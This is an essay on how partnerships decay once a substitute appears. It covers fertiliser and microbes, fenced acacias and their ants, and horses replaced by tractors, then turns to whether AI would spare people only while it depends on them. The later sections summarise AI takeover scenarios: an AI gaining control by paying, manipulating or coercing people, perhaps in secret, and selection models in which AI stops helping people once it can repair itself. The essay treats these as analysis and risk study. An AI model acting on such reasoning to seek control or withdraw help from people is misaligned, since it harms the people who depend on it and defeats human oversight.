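With the model's illustrative values of δ = 0.2 and c = 0.6, a population with an average of 0.8 begins to evolve smaller flowers once pollinators fall below about 62% of their maximum. Once the average has dropped to 0.6, even a full recovery of the pollinators would not reverse the trend, because p would have to exceed its maximum of 1. As in the coordination game for root fungi, a plant's gain depends on its neighbours. Where most flowers are small, insects visit rarely and seldom bring pollen from another plant.

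The result changes if insects compare the flowers in front of them and choose the largest. A plant with slightly larger flowers than its neighbours then always gets visits, and the population can recover. Acoca-Pidolle has preliminary evidence that pollinators mainly respond to absolute size, but nobody has measured this well. In the model, populations always end up either fully selfing or fully outcrossing, whereas many wild plants do both, and biologists still disagree about whether such mixtures are stable. The model also leaves out the effect of nectar on insect numbers. Including it would probably make recovery even harder.

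Family trees show few returns from self-pollination to outcrossing. In flaxes whose ancestors had two flower forms that promoted outcrossing, *Evolutionary Consequences of Repeated Loss of Distyly in Linum* inferred five losses of this arrangement and no reversals. Among 30 species of tropical orchids, *Multiple independent origins of auto-pollination in tropical orchids (Bulbophyllum)* inferred eight separate losses and no regains of the small flap that keeps a flower's own pollen off its stigma.

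*Turnera* may be an exception, because some selfing populations on Cuba and Jamaica seem to have gone back to outcrossing after selection moved their stigmas and anthers apart again. Barrett thinks plants can return to outcrossing if they still outcross some of the time and retain enough genetic variation in their flowers. Populations with very small flowers, such as those on some Bahamian islands, may have lost too much of that variation to return.

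## What happens when people supply the service instead

When a plant lost its fungi or insects long ago, biologists can rarely tell whether the substitute came before the loss. The order is much clearer when people supply the substitute, because there is usually a record of when the fertiliser, fence or engine arrived. The old partner was still providing its service at the time. These cases can therefore show whether a substitute is enough to weaken a working partnership, and what happens to the partner left behind.

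### Fertiliser

Fertiliser contains the same nitrogen and phosphorus that many plants and algae get from a partner in exchange for carbon. *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms* (Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile, 2016) combines 306 experiments from 76 studies that added nutrients to such partnerships and measured how both partners performed. On average, the plants and algae did about 65% better and their partners about 10% worse.

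| Partnership | Change in the plant or alga | Change in its partner |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and AM fungi | +68% | −24% |
| Plants and ectomycorrhizal fungi | +105% | −8% |
| Legumes and nitrogen-fixing bacteria | +45% | −30% |
| Algae and corals | +65% | −31% |
| Algae or cyanobacteria and lichen fungi | +15% | −13% |
| Algae and giant clams | +110% | +85% |

The figures for ectomycorrhizal fungi and for the algae in lichens are uncertain enough that there may have been no change. The clams are the clear exception. They can get up to 65% of their carbon by filtering food from the water, and they digest many of the algae they house, so having more algae probably fed them better.

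The effect depended on which nutrient the researchers added. Nitrogen reduced the performance of nitrogen-fixing bacteria by about 43%, while phosphorus, which they do not supply, had almost no effect. Phosphorus reduced the performance of AM fungi by about 25%, and the effect of nitrogen on them was smaller and less certain. These results fit substitution better than the idea that fertiliser is simply bad for microbes, since in that case both nutrients should have harmed both groups. As Shantz explains in UCSB's *Give and Take*, a plant that gets its nutrients elsewhere depends less on its partner and gives it less sugar in return.

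The 24% fall may overstate the loss of fungus, because many of the studies measured how much of a root sample the fungi occupied. If fertiliser also made the root system larger, the plant could hold as much fungus in total as before, spread more thinly.

The evidence from corals is harder to interpret because extra nitrogen may harm them in more than one way. Corals may limit the nutrients that reach the algae living inside them so that the algae release more carbon. Extra nitrogen would then let the algae keep the carbon and multiply at the coral's expense. But in *The Individual and Interactive Effects of Nitrogen and Phosphorus Enrichment*, Shantz (2016) reports that ammonium increased the density of the algae without affecting coral growth, whereas nitrate slowed coral growth without increasing the density of the algae. If substitution were the whole explanation, coral growth should have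 slowed most where the algae became densest. Some of the harm from nitrate probably has another cause, such as the damage to the algae's photosynthetic machinery that Shantz also found.

### Does the plant give less, or the fungus?

A combined average can't show which side of an exchange changed. In *Plant preferential allocation and fungal reward decline with soil phosphorus*, Ji and Bever (2016) measured both sides at once in crow garlic, a wild relative of the onion. They divided each seedling's roots between two pots, one with an AM fungus that helps this plant grow and one with an AM fungus that doesn't. They used radioactive carbon dioxide to trace where the plant sent its carbon, and a different radioactive form of phosphorus in each pot to measure how much phosphorus the plant received from each.

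In the poorest soil, the plant got 16 times as much labelled phosphorus from the side with the helpful fungus as from the side with the unhelpful one, and sent the helpful side 3.6 times as much carbon. When the soil contained four times as much phosphorus, the phosphorus ratio fell to 5.5, and the plant no longer sent significantly more carbon to one side than to the other. The share of its carbon that went to the roots with the helpful fungus fell from 35% to 10%, while the share that went to the roots with the unhelpful fungus stayed at about 10%.

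In every soil, the helpful fungus still delivered nearly five times as much phosphorus per unit of carbon as the other fungus. The most likely explanation is that the plant needed less phosphorus and so sent less carbon, and that the fungus delivered less because it received less. However, Ji and Bever could compare the two fungi only with each other, so they could have missed a decline in efficiency that both shared. Even in the richest soil, the plant grew better with the helpful fungus than without it, so the partnership had lost value but had not yet passed the break-even point.

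This result supports Bever's earlier model, in which unhelpful fungi spread as soil phosphorus rises. Ji and Bever expect heavily fertilised farming to cause this harmful spread in the long term, but the nine-week pot experiment could not test that.

### Bacteria in fertilised plots

Bacteria evolve fast enough for researchers to observe this kind of decline. At the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, ecologists have fertilised one plot in each of six fields with nitrogen since the late 1980s and left a neighbouring plot unfertilised. After about 20 years, Dylan Weese and colleagues collected nitrogen-fixing bacteria, or rhizobia, from both kinds of plot and grew clover with them in a greenhouse. Plants with bacteria from the fertilised plots produced 17–30% less biomass, according to *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms*, the University of Illinois' account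 of their 2015 paper. The same families of rhizobia lived in both kinds of plot, so the difference seemed to have evolved within those families.

*Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that used whole soil instead of selected strains. The soil came from plots that had received nitrogen for 33 years and from unfertilised plots. Clover given microbes from the fertilised soil grew 55% less than clover given microbes from the unfertilised soil. Relative to similar bacteria, clover's usual partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil as in the unfertilised soil, and many plants formed no nodules. Among the bacteria that did form nodules, a version of the symbiosis genes linked to poor service was more than 28 times as common in those from the fertilised soil.

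Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half the loss to rarer partners and half to worse ones, but their estimates support that split only loosely. Their statistical model put the effect of rarity at 0.44 standard deviations of plant biomass and the effect of the inferior genes at 0.25. The two effects did not differ significantly, but the second narrowly missed being significantly different from zero.

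The clover in this greenhouse received no nitrogen fertiliser, so the 55% loss suggests what clover might face if people stopped fertilising. The plants would no longer have the fertiliser, and their rhizobia would be scarcer and less helpful than before. Jennifer Lau, who worked on both experiments, told the LTER, a network of long-term ecological research sites, that only further experiments could show whether the bacteria would recover. Adding helpful rhizobia to the soil might not be enough, because the less helpful ones could outcompete them again.

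The bacteria's host plants did not clearly benefit either. Lau, Hammond and colleagues (2022) report in *Contemporary evolution rivals the effects of rhizobium presence* that legumes became rarer in the fertilised plots. In poor soil, nitrogen-fixing partners give clover an advantage over grasses. Fertiliser gives the grasses nitrogen too, and some of them may use it better than clover does. A substitute available to every species can therefore hurt one whose advantage came from its partner.

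Lau and colleagues also found that the change in the bacteria affected the soil. They planted 180 large pots with ten species from the fields. Pots with bacteria from the fertilised plots had about 10% less ammonium, a form of nitrogen that plants can use, than pots with bacteria from the unfertilised plots. Less helpful bacteria may therefore leave less nitrogen for the plants around clover as well.

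These results come from a single site, and other results differ. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* cites a study by Schmidt, Weese and Lau in which differences in crop management had little effect on how well rhizobia served their hosts. Management changes more than the nitrogen supply, so that study doesn't settle the question. Models also differ. Some predict that soil nitrogen will hardly affect the evolution of these bacteria, as long as plants can still cut off poor partners when nitrogen is plentiful. The Michigan results could mean that clover doesn't cut them off under those conditions.

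### Has breeding changed the crops?

Breeders usually select the best plants in fertilised fields, where using microbes well brings little advantage, so they might have unintentionally weakened crops' partnerships with microbes. The evidence is mixed. In 2007, Kiers, Hutton and Denison compared soybean varieties from six decades of breeding. The newer varieties lost more of their yield when their root bacteria included poor nitrogen fixers, which suggests that they were worse at favouring good fixers.

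In 2018, Martín-Robles and colleagues compared how 27 crops and their wild ancestors respond to AM fungi. The wild plants benefited from the fungi whether or not phosphorus was scarce, but the crops benefited only when it was. In 2012, however, Lehmann and colleagues combined earlier experiments on annual crops and found no evidence that newer varieties had lost the ability to respond to the fungi. Crops seem to have kept the partnership, but some may have become less able to benefit from it in rich soil or to tell good partners from bad ones.

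### Acacias behind a fence

The whistling-thorn acacia of East Africa feeds ants with nectar and houses them in hollow thorns, and the ants attack animals that browse on the tree. A fence also keeps browsing animals away, but it needs no food or shelter from the tree. *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores* (Palmer and colleagues, 2008) compared six open plots in Kenya with six plots where fences had kept out all wild herbivores heavier than 15 kg for ten years.

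Four species of ant compete for these trees. The most common, *Crematogaster mimosae*, defends its tree aggressively and depends on its nectar and hollow thorns. *Crematogaster sjostedti* defends its tree less, gets much of its food from other insects, and nests in holes that beetle larvae bore in the wood. Behind the fences, the trees had fewer working nectar glands and fewer hollow thorns. *C. mimosae* colonies were 47% smaller, and the share of trees they occupied was more than 30% lower. The share held by *C. sjostedti* doubled, which made it the most common ant there.

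The *C. mimosae* colonies that remained were also worse partners. When the researchers disturbed a tree, the ants' aggressive response was half as strong as in the open plots, and the ants were twice as likely to tend sap-sucking scale insects for their sugar. The trees in Kenya supplied less sugar, and the ants apparently made up for it by tending scale insects, which harmed the trees. In Way's experiment in the 1950s, by contrast, ants with a better source of sugar ate their scale insects.

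Trees with *C. sjostedti* grew more slowly than trees with other ants and died at twice the rate, according to eight years of records on more than 1,750 trees. These records alone could mean that *C. sjostedti* moves into trees that are already weak, but the team also removed the ant from some trees. After 18 months, wood-boring beetles had attacked these trees 77% less than trees where the ant remained. *C. sjostedti* nests in the beetles' holes and seems to encourage them, whereas *C. mimosae* appears to protect trees from them.

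A partner may therefore supply more than the service people have replaced. The fence protected the trees from elephants but not from beetles. When the trees gave *C. mimosae* less food and housing, they lost some of its protection against both. AM fungi can also help plants cope with drought, disease and toxic soil, but phosphorus fertilizer does not.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that a host keeps a partner only while no other source would provide the service for fewer resources. An acacia cannot add up everything its ants do. It produces more nectar and thorns in response to browsing, so it produces less of both when browsing stops, even if the ants are still worth feeding. A third ant species, *Crematogaster nigriceps*, bites off its tree's buds, and its trees hardly reduced their nectar or thorns behind the fences, possibly because they responded to the ants as they would to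 a browsing animal. Selection could eventually favour trees that respond differently, but the trees in this study were already several decades old when the fences went up, so their response was a change within their lifetimes rather than evolution.

Palmer and colleagues found the doubled death rate by comparing trees with different ants, not fenced trees with unfenced ones. It is reasonable to predict that more trees die overall behind the fences, but the researchers did not observe this. Fences also protect trees from browsing, and the density of trees of the size they studied was similar in fenced and unfenced plots.

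These trees made less nectar and fewer hollow thorns but still housed ants, so many of them had switched to a worse partner. Levin and Loch-Temzelides describe the trees as having stopped making both, and treat the case as abandonment. They add that such a partnership can re-form if the herbivores return, which may be true, but the trees can suffer a lot of damage first.

In July 2014, part of a fence broke, and for 12 days elephants could enter plots they had not entered for about 20 years. Young, Kimuyu and colleagues (2021), in *Naïve plant communities and individuals may initially suffer*, surveyed 550 trees and found much more elephant damage in these plots than in plots that had always been open, although the difference was significant only for trees taller than 4 metres. Damage was more than twice as high on trees with *C. sjostedti* as on other trees. The protected trees also had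 shorter spines and weaker chemical defences, so the change of ants was only part of the reason for the greater damage. Acacias may be able to rebuild some of their defences within weeks, but the elephants did the damage sooner than that.

### Horses and engines

Working horses and mules pulled ploughs, wagons and carriages, and people fed, sheltered and bred them. About 26 million lived on US farms at the end of the 1910s, when tractors and cars were beginning to replace them. The number fell to about 14 million by 1940 and about 3 million by 1960, as owners bred fewer foals and sent many of the older animals to slaughter.

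Horses could still pull as well as before, but they had to be fed every day, while an engine uses fuel only when it runs. Feed for horses and mules had taken up about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always some wage at which working horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. As in the break-even example, the old partner could not reduce what it took by enough to remain worth keeping.

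Horses were never obligate partners. Escaped ones live wild in the United States, and Young and colleagues mention concerns about the damage they do to the land. This independence let the species survive, but it did not maintain a population of 26 million. People kept most of the remaining horses for riding, racing and showing, while a smaller number still worked on ranches and Amish farms. Tractors and cars did not replace these services, and demand for them later raised the number of horses again, to several million.

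The change took about 40 years, far less time than most of the evolutionary losses described earlier. Farmers could choose between a tractor and a team of horses by comparing their costs, without waiting for a useful mutation, so the view that a partner lasts only while it is the cheapest source fits this case unusually well. They could also consider everything a horse did and keep horses for work a tractor could not do, whereas the acacias reduced what they gave their ants in response to a single cue.

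In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that people would become less important to production, much as horses had after the tractor arrived. The main objection is that people, unlike horses, own property and can vote. Those who own land, homes or shares in companies could receive part of what the machines produce even if nobody needed their work. Those who own little could vote for taxes and public payments that give them a share.

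This objection is a good reason to doubt that people would share the horses' fate, but it does not show that their labour would keep its value under full automation. It also depends on people's property rights and votes still counting once their work is no longer needed. In Leontief's comparison, other people own the machines and are bound by the same laws. If AI systems controlled the machines, the objection would hold only if those systems also respected people's property rights and votes.

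## The view that AI will spare people while it needs them

Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. In it, he predicted that machines would come to rule people as people rule horses and dogs. He expected them to rule kindly because they would need people to build, fuel and repair them, just as people need farm animals.

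The rest of the letter is less reassuring. Butler allowed that machines might eventually reproduce without human help, because people would benefit from giving them that ability, and he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. His comparison with horses is also less convincing now, because the number of farm horses fell sharply once tractors could do their work.

Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where an imaginary author answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. This author argues that red clover cannot set seed without bumblebees, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, and that people do for machines what the bees do for clover. Clover shows how complete such a dependence can be, but the field pansies around Paris suggest that it may not last.

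Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected machines to follow a similar course. Computer viruses already copied themselves but needed people to write them, and Farmer and Belin compared this dependence to that of the many natural organisms that cannot live without another species. At first, people would redesign such artificial organisms to benefit both sides. Later, the organisms could redesign themselves and might compete with people. Farmer and Belin thought economic incentives made this development unavoidable. They cited a NASA study of machines that would mine aluminium on the moon and use it to build copies of themselves.

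### Why killing everyone would be self-defeating

The research group AI Impacts applies Butler's point to modern AI in a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that the AI would then lose too, because people run the power stations and make the spare parts for the grid. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary skill is unwritten, and engineers learn it from one another on the job.

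A sufficiently capable AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it could not be sure of succeeding until it had practised, and practising would be hard to hide. People would notice an AI running a chip plant much more easily than they would notice its hidden goal. Robots with hands as good as human ones would not remove the problem, because most people have such hands and cannot make chips.

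This is a good argument against a sudden attack by an AI that cares about the distant future. An AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, although AI Impacts points out that it would also have less reason to seek power. An AI might also accept less certainty than the argument assumes. One reader objected that the post leaves out the AI's side of the problem and so misses partial solutions. For example, existing chips would keep working for a few years, and an AI might gamble on learning to replace them in that time.

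Even if the argument is right, it protects only the people whose work the AI needs. Power stations, mines and chip plants employ a small part of the world's population. Those workers need food, housing and medical care, so the AI would indirectly need many other people too, but probably not all eight billion.

### Control without self-sufficiency

Ajeya Cotra agrees that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone. But in January 2026 she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did important physical work. It might also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what it lacked, perhaps in secret. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly says that AI could rule by enslaving people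 even if it had no robots, but would need robots to rule a world without people.

AI Impacts considers this possibility and replies that an AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, in many countries, which is much harder than persuading a small group. That would be a serious obstacle if the AI had to persuade each worker, but companies already get these people to cooperate by paying them. An AI that controlled enough money or companies could do the same, and a technician at a power station would not need to know who ultimately controls the owner.

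People under such control might live well, but if they did worse than they would have without AI, the partnership would have become parasitic, even though AI still needed them. Needing people gives AI a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, which is much less than the kindness Butler expected. As with Way's ants and their scale insects, even that protection may end once AI no longer needs them.

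### Helping people as insurance

An AI that plans ahead might look after people because it expects to need them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether natural selection alone, without such foresight, would favour AI that benefits the people it depends on.

The individuals in their model are AI instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. Instances that behave the same way, such as the copies of one company's model, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. Each instance earns resources, such as revenue, that support instances in the next generation.

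A "self-directed" instance spends everything it earns on making more instances. An "aligned" one spends part of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health care or maintaining infrastructure. AI researchers usually call a system aligned if it has the goals people intended. Lo and Zhao use the word only for behaviour that benefits people but reduces the AI's own reproduction, whatever its goals, so "helpful" would be less confusing.

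Helping people can spread among AI lineages only if people treat helpful instances better than the rest. Suppose that helpful instances keep people prosperous, and that prosperous people are better at repairing AI. If people repair every lineage equally, those that contributed nothing benefit just as much, and the helpful lineage falls behind because it alone used resources to help. Butler's argument therefore fails for AI shaped by selection, even AI that cannot survive without people.

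In the model, people can choose which instances to restore first after a failure. The instances of a lineage share the same software and often the same data centres, so one fault can stop them all. If people restore the helpful instances first, helping works as insurance, because a lineage that helps grows a little more slowly in ordinary generations but loses less in a failure.

Suppose one generation in 50 brings a failure, helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, and people restore all the helpful instances and no others. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. A lineage in which every instance helps survives the failure intact but loses 10% in each of the other 49 generations, so it ends up at about 0.6% of the size it would have reached without losses. If only a fifth of the instances help, the lineage loses 2% in each ordinary generation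 and four-fifths of its instances in the failure. It ends up at about 7.4%, which is 13 times the size of the lineage that always helps.

### The two thresholds

The general version of this calculation uses seven quantities:

- p is the chance of a failure in any generation.
- m is the number of new instances that a self-directed instance pays for in an ordinary generation.
- c is the fraction of its resources that an instance gives up by helping.
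- H is the number of new instances that result when people restore one after a failure.
- A is the number that result from the lineage's own repairs, without people.
- s is people's accuracy. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- f is the fraction of the lineage's instances that help.

If people do nothing for AI except restore it after failures, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

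p log[A + (1 − s)H + f(2s − 1)H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)].

The first part of the formula covers failures, where a larger f raises growth as long as people are right more than half the time. The second part covers ordinary generations, where a larger f lowers growth. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a single disaster can undo the growth of many good generations. Selection favours the value of f that maximises the expression.

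That value is above zero only if people are accurate enough:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p].

The same condition can be written as a limit on how well the lineage repairs itself compared with how well people repair it:

A/H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

With the chance of failure and the cost of helping from the example, p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the formulas give these results:

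| People's accuracy (s) | Share of instances that help, with no self-repair | Self-repair at which helping stops (A/H) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 8% | 0.06 |
| 85.5% | 0% | 0 |

Even if people never make a mistake, selection stops favouring help once the lineage can restore a fifth as many instances as people can. At that point, people's repairs are no longer worth 10% of an instance's resources in every ordinary generation. AI could therefore stop helping people long before it was self-sufficient, just as the plant in the break-even example gives up a partner that is still useful.

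The result depends heavily on the assumption that people reward AI only after failures. Lo and Zhao also consider a reward in ordinary generations, worth a fraction B of what an instance normally earns. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, selection favours helping by every instance, however rare failures are and however well the lineage repairs itself. At 95% accuracy (s = 0.95) and a cost of 10% (c = 0.1), a reward of about 11% is enough.

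This second case seems closer to the present. The model assumes that an instance pays for a service to people out of its earnings, whereas most AI systems now earn money by serving customers. Pleasing a customer doesn't always benefit people in general, but when it does, ordinary payments are probably a stronger incentive to help than repairs after rare failures.

### How the need for people can wear away

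A lineage can also insure itself by spending resources on its own repair systems. In the model, each unit of resources spent on helping people yields (2s − 1)H/c extra restored instances after a failure. When a unit spent on self-repair yields more than that, selection shifts entirely from helping people to self-repair.

Lo and Zhao illustrate this with a 5% chance of failure, 95% accuracy and a 10% cost of helping. If H is 1, the switch comes when a unit of investment restores more than nine instances. At that point, the lineage goes from using about 4.5% of its resources to help people to using about 4.5% for self-repair and nothing for people. A small technical improvement can therefore end the help abruptly, with little warning in the AI's earlier behavior.

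A growing number of AI instances can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of repair, each instance gets less of it as the population grows, while its ability to repair itself stays the same. If people never make mistakes and can at first restore ten times as many instances as the lineage can, the figures in the table imply that selection would stop favouring help once the AI population had slightly more than doubled.

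If the AI population can keep growing through its own repairs alone, the help eventually disappears for good. If it can't, failures keep shrinking it, and help may become worthwhile again. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the help came and went repeatedly.

This second route applies better to machinery than to software. A technician can replace only one broken power supply at a time, but a single correction to a program can fix every copy. Lo and Zhao recognise this difference and assume later in the paper that one repair can fix any number of instances.

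People might also stop favouring helpful AI. Checking how systems behave takes effort, but it benefits everyone, including people who don't check. In a version of the model where people inherit the tendency to check, that tendency dies out if the benefits are shared equally. This argument is less convincing than the rest, because governments often use taxes to pay for services that benefit everyone, and people can change their behaviour within a generation.

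### What full dependence prevents

The human population may decline even if some AI instances help people. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful instances raise the population's growth and self-directed ones lower it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If a self-directed instance does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, and there is no limit to AI's influence, at least a third of instances must help to prevent a decline. In the example, selection favours a helpful share of at most 20%, which is too low.

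Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values, all with no self-repair and no ordinary rewards, to see how often selection would favour enough help. The share of helpful instances was large enough in 2.4% of them. This rose to 36.4% with a reward of 20% in ordinary generations. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges of values for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities of human survival. For instance, they have no record of past failures from which to estimate p.

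In this model, AI that depends completely on people cannot drive the human population permanently towards zero, even when it helps them too little. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer AI instances, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply. A smaller AI population does less harm to people, so their numbers can recover. If people became unable to restore any AI, the next failure would eliminate it. With a 2% chance of failure in each AI generation and 50 AI generations in each human one, the chance of such a failure within one human generation is at least 64%.

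This result supports the core of Butler's idea, but it implies only limited protection for people. The model treats population as a continuous quantity that can become extremely small and then grow again, so it does not rule out a fall to numbers from which real people could not recover. It also covers only harm that builds up gradually as AI spreads, not a deliberate attack. Finally, people are protected because AI collapses after it has harmed them, and that collapse could come too late to save them.

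The protection can disappear once AI can repair itself well enough to keep growing as people decline. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of cases. The outcome depended partly on luck, and people did better when AI was less reliable. In one run with five failures during the first human generation, AI spread slowly enough for people to grow in number, and their greater ability to repair AI made helping them more worthwhile. In another run with only one failure, AI spread faster and people declined towards zero.

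### Does selection shape how AI behaves?

The insurance argument requires some instances of a lineage to help while others do not, but copies of the same model may behave alike. Lo and Zhao also consider the case where all copies do the same thing in each generation. The lineage then cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either helping every time or never helping. With the figures used above and perfect accuracy, their formula implies that helping stops when self-repair reaches about 0.006 of what people can do, instead of 0.20. With no self-repair, people would have to be right 99.4% of the time for selection to favour helping. Real copies receive different requests and probably fall somewhere between the two cases, so the thresholds in the table are likely too generous.

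The model also assumes that an instance is lost if nobody restores it, but a trained AI is a file, and its owners can keep spare copies. A failure that stopped every instance might cost a company a few days of revenue without ending the lineage. Lasting damage to power supplies or chip production would fit the model better, and that is also the kind of damage AI most needs people to repair.

Selection may also be too slow to matter. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens when people use rewards and restrictions to make an AI population mostly helpful, then remove those controls. The populations typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to come close to the behaviour that selection favoured. Even at three months per generation, 600 generations would take 150 years. The chance of failure, the resources that helping requires and the quality of self-repair would all change many times before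 then. Developers can also change a model's behaviour within one generation by retraining it, which could speed up or reverse the change.

Evolution by selection requires that individuals vary, that they pass on their differences, and that those differences affect how many copies each leaves. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately created these conditions for language models, and notes that researchers still disagree about how far they hold for AI elsewhere. Companies make varied models and copy the successful ones, but they decide what to copy and can consider factors that a count of copies leaves out, such as safety tests and the law.

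*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection by people makes AI the opposite of selfish. Animals had to compete for resources, so they evolved to put their own survival and offspring first. People select AI for being useful, which favours submissive systems that flatter their users. On this view, the main danger is that AI will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs rather than try to dominate people. This is a fair objection to treating current AI like a wild species, but a system that learns to please people may not do what is good for them.

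The objection also depends on people continuing to choose which AI systems receive computing power. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will make this choice, at least at first, and so decide which lineages grow. As AI systems take over the design of their successors, how well they do this will increasingly shape later systems. Lo and Zhao's model is a better guide to that later period than to the present.

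Selection by people may not preserve AI's need for them, either. A data centre that needs fewer technicians costs less to run, so buyers who want useful and obedient machines will also favour machines that can maintain themselves. AI could become less dependent on people because people would want it to, which is the reason Butler gave in 1863, even if no lineages competed for survival.

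## How soon robots could do what AI needs people for

An AI company that wants cheaper computing has a reason to replace people at every step from the mine to the data centre. Machines have already taken over much more of the work at some steps than at others.

### What people still supply

Machines already do much of the work of supplying electricity. Software matches supply to demand on the grid from second to second, and solar farms run for long periods with almost nobody on site. But people still build power stations, deliver fuel and repair lines after storms, and robots have barely started on this work. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) shows a humanoid robot demonstrating the inspection of a power facility at a Beijing conference in August, but repairing a power line is much harder.

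Chip plants are also highly automated. Machines etch the circuits and carry the silicon wafers between steps, while people keep the machines adjusted and working. But chip plants depend on many other workplaces, and in some of these people do more of the work. Planned Obsolescence traces the supply chain back to the few mines that produce quartz pure enough for silicon wafers. Other factories make the machines that etch the chips.

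Of the work AI needs done, construction and repair depend most on people. Electricians, pipefitters and crane operators build the data centers. If a server fails, software can move its work elsewhere within seconds, but a technician usually replaces the broken part.

People also write examples for AI to learn from and grade its answers. AI needs less of this help in mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer. Training AI for physical work is harder because few people have recorded in detail how they do it, so robot makers collect the data themselves. Leju Robotics, a Chinese manufacturer, has robots in several data-collection centres, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). For now, such robots add to the work AI needs from people.

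AI also needs people for money and legal standing, which better robots cannot supply because both depend on people honouring them. AI systems earn money, but companies own the systems, collect the revenue, sign the contracts and pay for the chips and power. The law generally does not let an AI system own property or make a contract in its own name. AI would need money and legal standing only while people controlled the things it wanted to buy, so this need does not affect whether AI could survive if everyone died.

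### Where humanoid robots work now

People designed most buildings, tools and vehicles for human bodies, so a human-shaped robot could in principle take over many jobs without changes to the workplace. Shipments of humanoid robots have clearly grown very fast, though the true number is uncertain. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a lower count of 19,100, while the Chinese industry report that Tao and Zhang describe puts China's shipments alone above 40,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives the research firm IDC's figure of nearly 25,000.

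Most of these robots do nothing that AI needs. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and about 19% to receiving and guiding visitors. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, or about 4,000 robots worldwide in six months. Some work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and one company has tested its robots on battery production lines. None of the factories that Counterpoint names makes AI chips.

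Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public transport, according to the Russian news report *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (Infox.ru, 2026). In it, Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says most industrial projects are still experiments. Counterpoint had forecast in an earlier report, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027. To reach that, their share would have to rise about fourfold from early 2026.

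Toyota has announced a much larger programme of 400,000 robots from 2028. According to The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026), 150,000 would go to its own factories and 250,000 to its partners'. But the total includes non-humanoid robots and replacements for existing equipment, so it does not show how many more jobs robots will do.

### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

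AI systems would be self-sufficient, in Ajeya Cotra's sense, if they could keep their numbers growing indefinitely after every person had died. At first they could run more copies by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would need more chips, buildings and power, and would have to replace everything that wore out. They would also have to cope with new problems, such as an exhausted mine or a solar storm that damaged the grid.

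The definition depends on what AI controls as well as what it can do. An AI that could run a power station would still not meet it if people ran all the power stations and no robots were there to take over. Cotra doubts that the gap between what AI can do and what it controls would last more than about two years, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and adopts new technology quickly.

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones in the transition. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all without people, "parity" when removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. In plant and fungus terms, adequacy is roughly the point where an obligate partner becomes facultative, and supremacy is the point where it does better alone. Adequacy in making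 AI hardware would not quite make AI self-sufficient, because machines might make chips more slowly than the chips wore out.

Cotra thinks AI may already be close to adequacy in AI research, with parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could learn physical skills from much less data, so she expects the remaining work to be mainly building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

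The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects that last step to take far longer. In their 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years, so they disagree mostly about the physical world.

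### Do robots lack good minds or good hands?

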